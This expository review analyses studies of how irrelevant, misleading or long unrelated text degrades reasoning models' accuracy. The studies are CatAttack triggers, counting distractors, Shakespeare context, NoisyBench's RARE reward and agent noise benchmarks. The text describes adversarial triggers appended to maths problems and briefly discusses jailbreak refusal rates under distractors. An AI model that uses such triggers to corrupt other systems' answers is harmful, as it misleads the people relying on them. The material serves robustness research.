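Rajeev and colleagues write that the added sentences have nothing to do with the context, so "humans ignore them when instructed to solve the problem", but they didn't test this. The only people who took part checked the altered questions and solved them for comparison. These people knew what they were looking for, and there was no condition without the added sentences to compare their results with. *Outfox AI with a cat*, a trade news item from Safety News, repeated the claim and added that AIs do not ignore the sentences.

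In a Hacker News discussion from July 2025, copied on frontpage, several readers asked for a human control group. One who had marked many university exams said that students sometimes match a single word in a question to a familiar pattern and do something completely wrong. Another asks job candidates who finish early "What about x?" when x makes no difference, and says about half of them assume it must matter. Others replied that the cat fact is labelled as an aside and wouldn't confuse a competent student. These are only anecdotes, but the interview question is a good parallel to the hint because in both cases the person asking seems to be offering guidance.

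The psychological studies described earlier don't show how people would handle the cat fact, because their irrelevant details mostly belonged to the story of the problem. People could plausibly ignore it almost perfectly, or lose a percentage point or two of accuracy, as R1 did with the other sentences. Finding out would take a large experiment. Even if every answer were independent, researchers would need about 1,500 answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 1.5% to 3%.

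### The later version and newer models

Rajeev and colleagues revised the study in July 2025 and presented it at COLM, a conference on language models. According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, the later tests used 1,000 GSM8K problems, and some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. Safety News gives the same figure for a group that includes DeepSeek V3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4. Neither account gives the error rates behind it. A 700% increase from 1% adds 7 wrong answers per hundred, while the same increase from 5% adds 35. GSM8K also contains many problems about pay and spending, and the savings advice is related to those.

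Weights & Biases also describes attempts to protect the models. Telling a model to ignore unrelated statements reduced errors but did not eliminate them, as in the older GSM-IC experiments. Fine-tuning on examples helped some models, but sentences not in the training data still misled them.

There seems to be no published replication of CatAttack on models from late 2025 or 2026. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but it alters steps in a chain of thought instead of adding unrelated sentences. CatAttack's code is public, so a replication would be fairly easy. Its default limit of 2,048 tokens per answer is shorter than any of R1's published examples, so a test of reasoning models would need a higher limit. Otherwise it could cut off long answers and count them as wrong, making a change in length look like a loss of accuracy.

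## Whether longer reasoning reduces distraction

Longer reasoning gives a model more time to discard a distractor, but also more chances to use it. On some trivially easy questions, certain models make more mistakes when they reason longer about the numbers surrounding the question. On hard problems, long irrelevant text makes models reason less and get more answers wrong, and extra checking recovers only part of the lost accuracy. Much of the evidence compares long and short answers from the same model, which can mislead because an answer may be long because the model was already stuck.

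### Counting two games

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models counting questions whose answer is always 2. A typical prompt begins "You have an apple and an orange", continues with one to five distractors, and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The distractors are either statements with numbers, such as probabilities, or snippets of Python code that suggest other ways of counting. There are 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor.

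In one question, you have a board game and a video game. There is a 13% probability that they are imported and a 61% probability that they came from certain friends. A friend says you are very unlikely to have more than 38 games and that the number is probably divisible by 2. With its thinking mode off, Claude Opus 4 wrote a few lines of working and answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 reasoning tokens, it considered 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages, and it answered 26 because 13 × 2 is even and less than 38.

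Nothing justifies an answer of 26, but some doubt about an answer of 2 is reasonable. Owning a board game and a video game doesn't rule out owning others, and the friend's remark about 38 games suggests the total is uncertain.

### Accuracy at different lengths

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the *controlled* setup, the prompt gave a token budget and told the model that it must use all of it. OpenAI's models don't accept a budget in tokens, so they ran at their built-in low, medium and high settings. In the *natural* setup, the prompt gave no budget. The researchers sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks. With the numerical distractors, accuracy changed as follows as reasoning got longer:

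| Model | Controlled | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Fell | Fell |
| OpenAI o3-mini and o3 | Stayed near 100% | Stayed near 100% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | Rose with several distractors | Fell slightly with several distractors |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rose at first, then levelled off | Fell |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No clear trend | Fell steeply |

Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both setups. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but only in the natural setup. The o3 model's accuracy was stable, perhaps partly because it wrote shorter chains of thought than Opus 4 or R1.

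The Python snippets distracted OpenAI's models more than Opus 4, although the paper's abstract says that OpenAI's models resist distractors. Opus 4's score on those questions fell from near 100% to about 80% as it reasoned for longer. OpenAI's models improved with longer reasoning in the controlled setup, but they still scored lower than Opus 4 did after its decline.

Models told to spend thousands of tokens on a trivial question might treat it as a trick question, so Gema and colleagues also ran tests in which they told models that they needn't use the whole budget. All three Claude models still got worse with longer reasoning, so the instruction to use the budget can't be the whole explanation. Every counting question had at least one distractor, however, so the tests don't show how often the models would go wrong if they reasoned at length without any. The best substitute is to compare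 questions with fewer and more distractors, and the Claude models' accuracy fell further when there were more.

Other distractors had almost no effect at any length. Gema and colleagues tried remarks about AI alignment, cognitive biases and the philosophy of perception, and the largest drop was about 2 points. One remark included a rival answer, the claim that 90% of models agree with the user that the total is 4. These remarks may have had little effect because they gave the models nothing to work out, unlike the code and the probabilities. The researchers instead conclude that models can recognise distractors from an unrelated domain, but they also describe the Python snippets as out-of-domain, and those did a lot of harm.

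Gema and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on the hardest distractors from GSM-IC, an older set of school math problems with one irrelevant sentence added, and found that accuracy stayed roughly flat as reasoning grew longer. The models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these problems, so the result doesn't show what would happen at the lengths where Opus 4 failed to count two games.

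### Predicting a student's grades

Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict the grades of 500 real students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts about their daily lives. Hours of study correlated with grades at 0.73, while sleep, stress and physical activity were much weaker predictors. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress.

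One student, whose grade was 7.3, studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and exercised for 9. Opus 4 predicted a grade of 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. In its longest chain of thought, it reasoned that so much exercise and so little sleep would leave the student exhausted.

The trend was less consistent across models than in the counting task. When the researchers set the reasoning budget, errors increased with length for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1, but decreased for Qwen3-32B. When the models chose their own length, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse with longer reasoning.

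Sleep and exercise aren't strictly distractors, because someone who hasn't seen the data could sensibly expect them to matter. Adding 8 or 16 students with known grades to the prompt made predictions more accurate and removed the effect of reasoning length for every model except o3-mini. The models' main problem was therefore probably a lack of evidence about which facts were useful. They resemble Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students, who also used more of the information when predicting grades but were no better at choosing it.

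### When a long answer is a symptom

Sampling several answers to the same question controls for the fact that hard questions get longer answers, but not for the effect of early mistakes. A model that makes an early mistake and then finds a contradiction will probably write more and also be more likely to answer wrongly.

If a model reasons longer when it gets stuck, accuracy can fall steeply with length even though length causes none of the errors. Suppose a model gets stuck on one attempt in five. Its stuck attempts are long and correct half the time, while all the others are short and correct, so its overall accuracy is 90%. Out of five attempts at a question, the shortest is almost never a stuck one, so the shortest answers are nearly 100% accurate. The longest is a stuck one 67% of the time, so the longest answers are only 66% accurate.

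Gema and colleagues' results on logic puzzles suggest that this happens in practice. Each puzzle gives dozens of clues and asks for one person's position in a row. All but the largest puzzles include distracting clues. In the natural setup, longer answers were less accurate for all nine models. In the controlled setup, accuracy tended to rise with the reasoning budget for the three Claude models and o3-mini, and showed no clear trend for the other five. If length itself caused the errors, larger budgets should have lowered accuracy too.

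Shorter answers also tend to be more accurate when there are no distractors. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) finds that harder questions need longer reasoning, but that among chains for the same question, shorter ones are more accurate. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) finds the same pattern and traces it to the share of failed steps in a chain, which predicts accuracy more consistently than length does. Lee and colleagues also ranked answers by length. With hard negatives added, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark, including two where they had been more accurate without them. However, hard negatives could cause that reversal just by making the model get stuck more often.

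The controlled setup is better evidence because it tests every question at every reasoning budget, so a model's confusion on one attempt can't determine which budget it gets. By this standard, the main evidence that longer reasoning increases distraction is the Claude models' results on the counting task.

### Less reasoning after long irrelevant text

In Gema and colleagues' tests, more distractors led to longer reasoning. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found the opposite when they put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before a maths problem. These are the results on 400 olympiad-level problems:

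| Model | Accuracy, problem alone (%) | Accuracy, after Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

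Qwen3.5-27B used 43% fewer reasoning tokens and lost 6.7 points, while gpt-oss-120b used 51% fewer and lost 9.8. Gemini's 2.5-point drop is only ten problems and could be due to chance.

Models also usually reasoned less when the problem followed an unrelated exchange in the same chat. The largest reduction was 74%, for Gemini on a set of graduate-level science questions, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b used 66% fewer tokens after the Shakespeare text, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. How much less a model reasons is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy it loses.

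Rodionov and colleagues also gave models two olympiad problems at once. Accuracy fell by 9.8 to 19.9 points, and the models reasoned less about each problem. But the models had to solve both problems, so neither was a distractor.

Even a few hundred tokens of Shakespeare shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on an easier set of maths problems, and longer passages shortened it by about half. In a separate test on 30 of the olympiad problems, each run 50 times, most of the accuracy loss was on the medium and hard ones.

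### Fewer checks

The models still identified the right problem to solve. When Qwen3-32B mentioned the Shakespeare text at all, it usually called it irrelevant and went back to the maths. But the added text shortened its reasoning, especially after it had reached a candidate answer. On average, it first stated a candidate answer after 698 tokens with the added text, 12% fewer than the 797 it took when the problem was alone. The rest of the chain, where a model would normally check its work, shrank by 36%.

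To test whether the added text caused this directly, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished chains of thought that Qwen3-32B had written after the Shakespeare text. The model then rewrote the ending with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. It finished its reasoning within the 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no Shakespeare, 26% with 128 tokens of it, and 46% with 16,000. The frequency of the word "wait", which often introduces a check, fell from 11% to 5%. The earlier reasoning was identical each time, so the difference must have come from the prompt.

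The added text also increased the model's stated confidence. When Rodionov and colleagues asked it to rate the same unfinished chains, it gave the highest rating to 41% of them with no added text and to 85% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The increase was unwarranted because the added text contained no evidence about the answer.

### Making the model check again

If missing checks cause the errors, more checking should restore accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues tested this by adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of reasoning chains the model had written with the Shakespeare text in its prompt. The model then continued reasoning, with the text either kept or removed. In another test, they prompted the model to use maximum effort from the start.

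| Condition | Gemma 4 31B, accuracy (%) | Gemma 4 31B, tokens | Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy (%) | Qwen3.5-27B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 72.7 | 9,240 | 74.5 | 28,771 |
| After Shakespeare | 67.0 | 6,252 | 67.8 | 16,415 |
| Extra check, Shakespeare still there | 68.3 | 8,058 | 68.5 | 18,191 |
| Extra check, Shakespeare removed | 71.8 | 10,301 | 69.3 | 19,865 |
| Maximum effort, Shakespeare still there | 70.9 | 7,198 | 70.5 | 15,960 |

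When the irrelevant text was left in, the extra check fixed about five of the 400 problems for Gemma and three for Qwen, which could easily be chance. Removing the text helped Gemma much more. Asking for maximum effort recovered more than half of Gemma's loss and about 40% of Qwen's, although Qwen used slightly fewer tokens than before. The same request made gpt-oss-120b reason 14% longer, but its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 61.8%.

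Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT, on problems that often came after passages of Shakespeare or unrelated chats. Afterwards, its reasoning was almost as long with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare as without. But the Shakespeare still lowered the model's accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the training. With 32,000 tokens of earlier chat, the loss was 6.3 points, compared with 5.4 before. The training restored the length of the reasoning but hardly changed the loss of accuracy, so short reasoning can't be the only cause of the errors.

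*Does Thinking More Always Help?* reports that, even without irrelevant text, prompting a model to keep thinking, for example with "Wait", improves accuracy at first and then lowers it. The paper attributes the decline to greater variation in the model's output.

### Thinking switched on and off

*Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared two small models with their thinking modes on and off. Its dataset, SciAux, has 6,828 multiple-choice school questions with added passages of about 35 tokens each, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to be helpful, irrelevant or misleading.

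One question asks which figure of speech describes a restaurant that nobody goes to anymore because "it's too crowded". The choices are apostrophe and paradox, and the answer is paradox. One helpful text defines paradox and the other defines apostrophe. An irrelevant text defines hyperbole, and a misleading one says that a paradox is just an exaggeration. The misleading texts are therefore corrupted content, while the irrelevant ones are on-topic distractors. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

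| Added text | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Hunyuan-7B, off | Hunyuan-7B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| Helpful, first text | 90.3 | 97.1 | 81.6 | 89.3 |
| Helpful, second text | 85.9 | 94.3 | 71.4 | 84.7 |
| Irrelevant, first text | 85.5 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 82.5 |
| Misleading, first text | 76.2 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Misleading, both texts | 74.9 | 77.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |

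Irrelevant text did little harm. With thinking on, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.5 points, too large a drop to be chance with this many questions, and Hunyuan-7B's by about half a point. The second helpful text lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.9 points, slightly more than the irrelevant text did. In the restaurant question, that text correctly defines the wrong option, so "helpful" doesn't always describe its effect.

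Zhao and colleagues conclude that thinking amplifies the harm from misleading text, and the drops in score support this. The first misleading text lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 10 points with thinking off and 16 with it on, which is also a larger share of the clean score (17% against 12%). But thinking still gave the higher score in every row of the table except the last one for Hunyuan-7B. Someone who expects misleading text would usually do better to leave thinking on, although it would help less than it does with clean text.

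These comparisons can't isolate the effect of length. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", notes that switching thinking on or off also changes the prompt template. It uses token limits instead, which change only the amount of reasoning but can cut it off midway.

Long reasoning can also strengthen a mistake the model made by itself. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions with no documents to consult. More reasoning didn't reliably improve accuracy, and in some cases the models invented details to support an early wrong belief.

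### Why length changes in both directions

Misleading text produced the longest answers in SciAux, and extra probability statements made the Claude models reason longer about two fruits. In Al Nazi and colleagues' Bangla problems, related details nearly doubled Qwen3-8B's output. Adding a long, irrelevant passage of Shakespeare shortened the reasoning instead. One explanation is that a detail that seems usable gives the model more to work out before it settles on an answer, while a long irrelevant passage mainly reduces the checking afterwards.

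Irrelevant text on the same subject as the problem doesn't necessarily lengthen the reasoning. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the Shakespeare with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, which weren't chosen to fit the problem, Qwen3.5-27B used even fewer tokens (15,465) with about the same accuracy (68.0%). A detail probably lengthens the reasoning only if it looks useful for the particular question.

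Whether extra reasoning helps also depends on how good the model's first answer is. Claude Opus 4 could count two games almost perfectly without reasoning, so thinking for longer could hardly improve its score and could easily lower it. On the olympiad problems, the models got between a sixth and about a quarter of the answers wrong even when nothing was added to the problem, so checking their work could catch errors. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that, on ordinary questions, the length of reasoning matters most when a model solves the question only some of the time, and makes little difference when the model finds it easy or nearly impossible.

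The shortening may begin early in the training that turns a base model into a reasoning model. Rodionov and colleagues gave the Shakespeare text to several versions of Olmo 3. Every reasoning version wrote less with the text than without it, including the version that had only learned to imitate worked solutions and had not yet had reinforcement learning. The ordinary chat version wrote about 26% more with the text.

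## What reinforcement learning teaches models about noise

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to ignore noise only if ignoring it earns more reward, and clean problems contain no noise to ignore. When Lee and colleagues added noise to the training problems, an outcome reward improved scores on noisy tests, and an extra reward for citing useful information improved them a little more. It is less clear whether ordinary reasoning training makes models more or less distractible. Comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning models give mixed results, and some of the published conclusions don't match the published numbers.

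### What an outcome reward pays for

Lee and colleagues trained models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several solutions to the same problem. Training makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. If every solution earns the same reward, training doesn't favour any of them.

In the clean version of the baker's problem, a model that uses every number it sees and a model that first checks whether each number matters will both answer 12. Both earn the full reward, so training doesn't favour checking.

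If the problem also includes the clause about five smaller rolls, the model might write three solutions. In solution A, it ignores the clause and answers 12. In B, it subtracts the five, corrects the mistake, and also answers 12. In C, it answers 7. The rewards are 1, 1 and 0, with an average of two thirds, so training encourages A and B equally and discourages C. An outcome reward on noisy problems therefore teaches some filtering, because solutions that use the distractor fail more often. But a lucky guess gets the same reward, and Lee and colleagues add that the reward can't distinguish a wrong answer caused by distraction from one caused by ignorance.

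The argument shows only that training on clean problems doesn't directly reward filtering. A model could still learn to filter indirectly, because checking its work helps on hard problems and may also expose numbers that don't belong. In the 2024 test with the kiwis, o1-preview kept more of its accuracy than GPT-4o did, although the two models may differ in more than their reasoning training. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

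### Eleven tests with three kinds of noise

Lee and colleagues' benchmark, NoisyBench, has eleven datasets covering document search, reasoning, tool use and what the researchers call alignment, which includes BBQ, a test of social bias. Besides hard negatives, the noise consists of 100 random documents or 20 random chat histories per problem. Most of the added material is longer than 12,000 tokens, so even the mildest condition is much closer to the long passages of Shakespeare than to one sentence about a library.

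These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on eight of the eleven datasets, in percent:

| Dataset | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition maths) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| BBEH-Mini (logic) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| MultihopRAG (search) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Musique (search) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
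| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| TauBench retail (tool use) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| TauBench airline (tool use) | 52.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 44.0 |

Across all eleven datasets, the unweighted average falls from 80.2 to 74.2 with random documents, 67.3 with random chats and 57.0 with hard negatives. Five datasets (BBEH-Mini, MultihopRAG, Musique, BBQ and TauBench retail) account for 86% of the loss from hard negatives. On AIME25 the loss is 4.5 points, or between one and two problems out of 30. The AIME25 distractors were much shorter than the others, so this result doesn't show that maths is more resistant to noise.

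The size of the harm also varies between models, and the variation is hard to explain. With hard negatives on MultihopRAG, five of the seven models scored between 26% and 33%, while gpt-oss-120b scored 72.4% and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 63.3%, each within 7 points of its clean score. Lee and colleagues ran those two models through a different service from the rest, which is one possible cause of the gap. Also, Qwen3-30B scored 28.0% in this comparison but 61.0% in the same paper's training experiments, before any training, on what should be the same test. The large drops on MultihopRAG may partly reflect how the researchers ran the test.

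The scoring rules add to the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues say that most scores are *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* answers is right. They set *k* to 8 where the original test doesn't specify it. Random guessing among GPQA's four options would score 90% with eight answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 30.0% on the clean version, so that figure probably comes from single answers. TauBench counts a task only if all *k* attempts succeed, which can exaggerate a drop. If *k* were 4 and the tasks were equally hard, Gemini's fall from 74.8% to 25.2% in the retail test would correspond to a fall from about 93% to 71% on each attempt.

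The drop of "up to 80%", examined in the opening section, comes from one weak model. The paper's introduction applies the figure to a group of models "including Gemini-2.5-Pro", but Gemini-2.5-Pro's published drop was less than half as large. The 80% figure also appears in the abstract that Lee and colleagues submitted, under a slightly different title, to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

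### Random text and social bias

Lee and colleagues also claim that random distractors are enough to bypass a model's guardrails, but the drops they cite as evidence come from the hard-negative condition. In that condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, and DeepSeek-R1-0528's fell from 93.0% to 33.7%. With random documents, Gemini scored 90.0% and DeepSeek 87.0%. With random chats, they scored 84.0% and 85.0%.

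Random text did some harm, though much less than the paper reports. In one BBQ question, a lawyer and a bartender discuss how they ended up in their jobs, and the model must identify who did very well in high school. The right answer is that the question doesn't give enough information to tell. After a random document, one model chose the lawyer, reasoning that bartenders in "many stereotypical narratives" are weaker students.

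The hard negatives are more ambiguous. In another question, Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar refused to sign a school permission slip, and the model is asked who strictly obeys their husband. The question alone doesn't contain enough information to tell. But the hard negative adds stories about the same two people, and in one of them, according to the model's chain of thought, Noor listens to Omar, apparently her husband, and accepts his view. The model answered Noor. Lee and colleagues instructed the model that wrote the distractors never to make a different answer correct, but a reader who took these stories as evidence might well have answered Noor too.

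A separate test of guardrails gives little support to the claim. Lee and colleagues measured how often models refused *jailbreak* prompts, which disguise harmful requests so that a model will comply. Adding random documents raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average refusal rate from 38.1% to 49.0%, lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 82.3% to 75.9%, and hardly changed DeepSeek-R1-0528's. They suggest that distractors might make the signs of a jailbreak easier to detect, but leave this for future work.

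### A reward for finding the useful part

To see whether training could help, Lee and colleagues built a dataset called NoisyInstruct. Its problems come with a distractor, with a *hint*, with both, or with neither. A hint is a passage of useful background, written by a language model, that doesn't contain the answer. They used the data to train three models that could already reason, and they compared four remedies:

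- **Prompting** tells the untrained model how to find the relevant parts of a long text.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model to imitate model answers that include the useful reference.
- **Outcome reward** uses GRPO and pays for a correct final answer in a valid format.
- **Rationale-aware reward (RARE)** adds a payment for identifying the useful information.

To earn the RARE reward, the model has to copy or paraphrase the helpful information and put it between two markers in its output. A second language model compares that passage with the reference and scores it 1 or 0. In the baker's problem, suppose solution A cites only the three numbers it needs, while solutions B and C also cite the smaller rolls and miss the RARE reward. If the two rewards are added together, the totals are 2, 1 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. Training now favours A over B, although both answered 12.

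RARE is a simple process reward, but it scores what the model cites, not each step of its reasoning. A model could cite the right facts and still use the wrong ones. It could also earn the reward without quoting anything. In the published example, a physics question, the passage between the markers contains only the model's own calculation.

### How much the training helped

The paper summarises each remedy with the same kind of harmonic mean as before. The plain averages of the eleven scores, in percent, are easier to compare:

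| Model and noise | No remedy | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 46.6 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 47.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, random chats | 43.0 | 42.8 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard negatives | 34.4 | 35.5 | 25.2 | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random documents | 36.2 | 39.7 | 41.3 | 42.6 | 45.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random chats | 37.2 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 35.2 | 38.9 |
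| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, hard negatives | 26.8 | 33.2 | 34.7 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, random documents | 52.6 | 52.8 | 37.9 | 53.3 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, random chats | 53.7 | 54.1 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, hard negatives | 50.3 | 50.9 | 33.7 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

The outcome reward alone scored higher than using no remedy in eight of the nine rows, with an average gain of 3.3 points across all nine. Adding RARE raised the average by another 2.3 points and gave the best score in every row. Lee and colleagues fairly conclude that an outcome reward alone fails to ensure robustness, but that reward produced more than half of the total improvement.

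One published average makes RARE look far better than this. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, Lee and colleagues report an average of 55.5 with RARE, 38.1 with the outcome reward alone and 35.7 with no remedy. But the eleven RARE scores behind that average have a harmonic mean of 44.6, so the improvement over no remedy is about 25%, not the 55% in the paper. Nearly half of RARE's advantage over the outcome reward with random documents comes from one dataset, BBEH-Mini, where the score rose from 15.9% to 33.4%. In the other two noise conditions, the same model scored about 22% on that dataset with RARE.

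Fine-tuning usually made models much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a model could already do. Training on distractors had worked well on GSM-DC, where the training and test problems were much more alike. Only the result for R1-Distill-Llama-8B with random documents changes with the choice of average. Fine-tuning raised its plain average by 5 points, but the published average dropped by 23% because its score on the retail test fell from 1.7% to 1.1%.

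The nine rows are also weaker evidence than they appear. They come from only three models, each tested with three kinds of noise, and Lee and colleagues report no repeated training runs. If RARE made no difference, it would still score higher on all three models by chance one time in eight. The baselines are also inconsistent, since two of the three untrained models have different scores here than in the main comparison. Qwen3-4B scored 60.0% on AIME25 with random documents there, but 18.7% here.

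### Better filtering or better answers

The trained models may have improved for reasons other than filtering. Perfect filtering could only bring a model back to its score on clean problems. Before training, R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 30.0% on clean GPQA problems. After training with RARE, it scored 39.1% on the same problems with random documents added and 38.1% with hard negatives. Training with the outcome reward alone gave almost the same scores, 38.8% and 37.1%. Training must therefore have made the model better at answering the questions or at presenting its answers.

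Lee and colleagues report that RARE also raised scores on clean problems, but they show this only in a chart of averages. Without exact clean scores for each trained model, readers can't calculate its accuracy drop or relative robustness, or tell how much of the gain came from ignoring noise. The best direct evidence that the models learned to ignore noise is another chart, which shows the share of distracted chains of thought falling during training with RARE.

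Compared with the outcome reward alone, RARE added 1.9 points on the three search datasets, where there is a source to find, and 2.4 points on the other eight. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard negatives, it scored lower than the outcome reward on all three search datasets. If RARE works by teaching models to find the right source, it should have helped most on those datasets. The extra reward may help partly by making models state the relevant background before they answer, whether or not the prompt contains any.

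The models might have learned more from longer training prompts. During reinforcement learning, a prompt could contain at most 4,096 tokens, about a third the length of most distractors in the test.

None of these experiments tests the argument about clean problems, because every training run used NoisyInstruct. A direct test would train two copies of one base model with an outcome reward, one on clean problems and the other on the same problems with distractors, and give both the same noisy test. Lee and colleagues didn't include any base models either, although a later section describes a comparison of that kind for vision-language models.

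### Agents with thinking on and off

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a search engine. Lee and colleagues found that giving tools to three of their models improved scores on clean problems but lowered them on noisy ones. They suggest that agents rely on what their tools return, so a misleading passage picked up early keeps affecting later steps.

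*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested about two dozen models as agents and compared *thinking* models, which reason before they act, with others. The researchers added noise to the user's messages or the tools' output while keeping each task solvable. A language model wrote the noise, following a prompt that the researchers had tuned to make a strong agent such as o3 fail. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. Yet on one set of customer-service tasks, tool noise lowered o3's score by 19%, the smallest relative drop of any model.

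Wang and colleagues' table supports only part of their conclusion that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related and that thinking models are less robust in most scenarios. Their table includes eight models in both thinking and non-thinking versions. The table below shows the percentage of its clean score that each version lost to tool noise in two sets of tasks.

| Model | τ²-bench, thinking off | τ²-bench, thinking on | VitaBench, thinking off | VitaBench, thinking on |
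|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37 | 33 | 23 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 22 | 17 | 20 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 39 | 37 | 24 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45 | 47 | 38 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 38 | 31 | 31 |
| GLM-4.5 | 32 | 30 | 29 | 26 |
| GLM-4.6 | 35 | 25 | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 36 | 36 | 28 |

The thinking version lost a smaller share of its score than the non-thinking version for six of the eight models on τ²-bench and for five on VitaBench, with one tie. When the noise was in the user's messages on τ²-bench, the models split evenly. Many of these differences are within the variation between runs, so it is reasonable to describe thinking and robustness as "not closely related", but the paired results don't support the paper's claim that thinking makes agents less robust. The paper bases that claim on the averages of two groups that contain partly different models.

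Wang and colleagues looked at the models' reasoning to explain the supposed weakness. They report that thinking models often mistake noise for a meaningful signal and then build an elaborate argument around it. They blame training data from which developers have removed the noise. This repeats the earlier argument about clean problems, and it is still a hypothesis because the study didn't compare models trained on clean data with models trained on noisy data.

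A solver also can't ignore most of the noise in AgentNoiseBench. Some tools fail outright or return false or incomplete data, and some users contradict themselves. Tool failures did the most damage. Redundant information, the type closest to an ordinary distractor, had a relatively mild effect.

### Models as judges

Reasoning models came out better in an earlier study of models that judge other models' answers. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, added an irrelevant sentence to one of the answers under comparison, such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend". They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same family, and Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained on R1's outputs. On one set of answer pairs, Emerton-DPO, the judges chose the better answer this often, in percent:

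| Judge | No added sentence | Sentence in the better answer | Sentence in the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 | 40 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 56 | 82 |
| Llama 3.3 | 80 | 60 | 87 |
| Llama trained on R1's outputs | 78 | 74 | 71 |

When the sentence was in the better answer, V3 lost 30 points and R1 lost 12 (the paper gives R1's relative drop, 18%). Llama 3.3 lost 20 points and its reasoning version lost 4. On a second set of answer pairs, the two ordinary models lost 20 and 16 points and the two reasoning models lost 6 and 1.

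It is debatable whether this counts as distraction. Three of the four judges scored higher when the sentence was in the worse answer, so they seem to have marked down whichever answer contained it. A careful human judge might do the same, since a stray remark about hiking makes an answer slightly worse. The reasoning models may simply have given the remark less weight relative to the rest of the answer.

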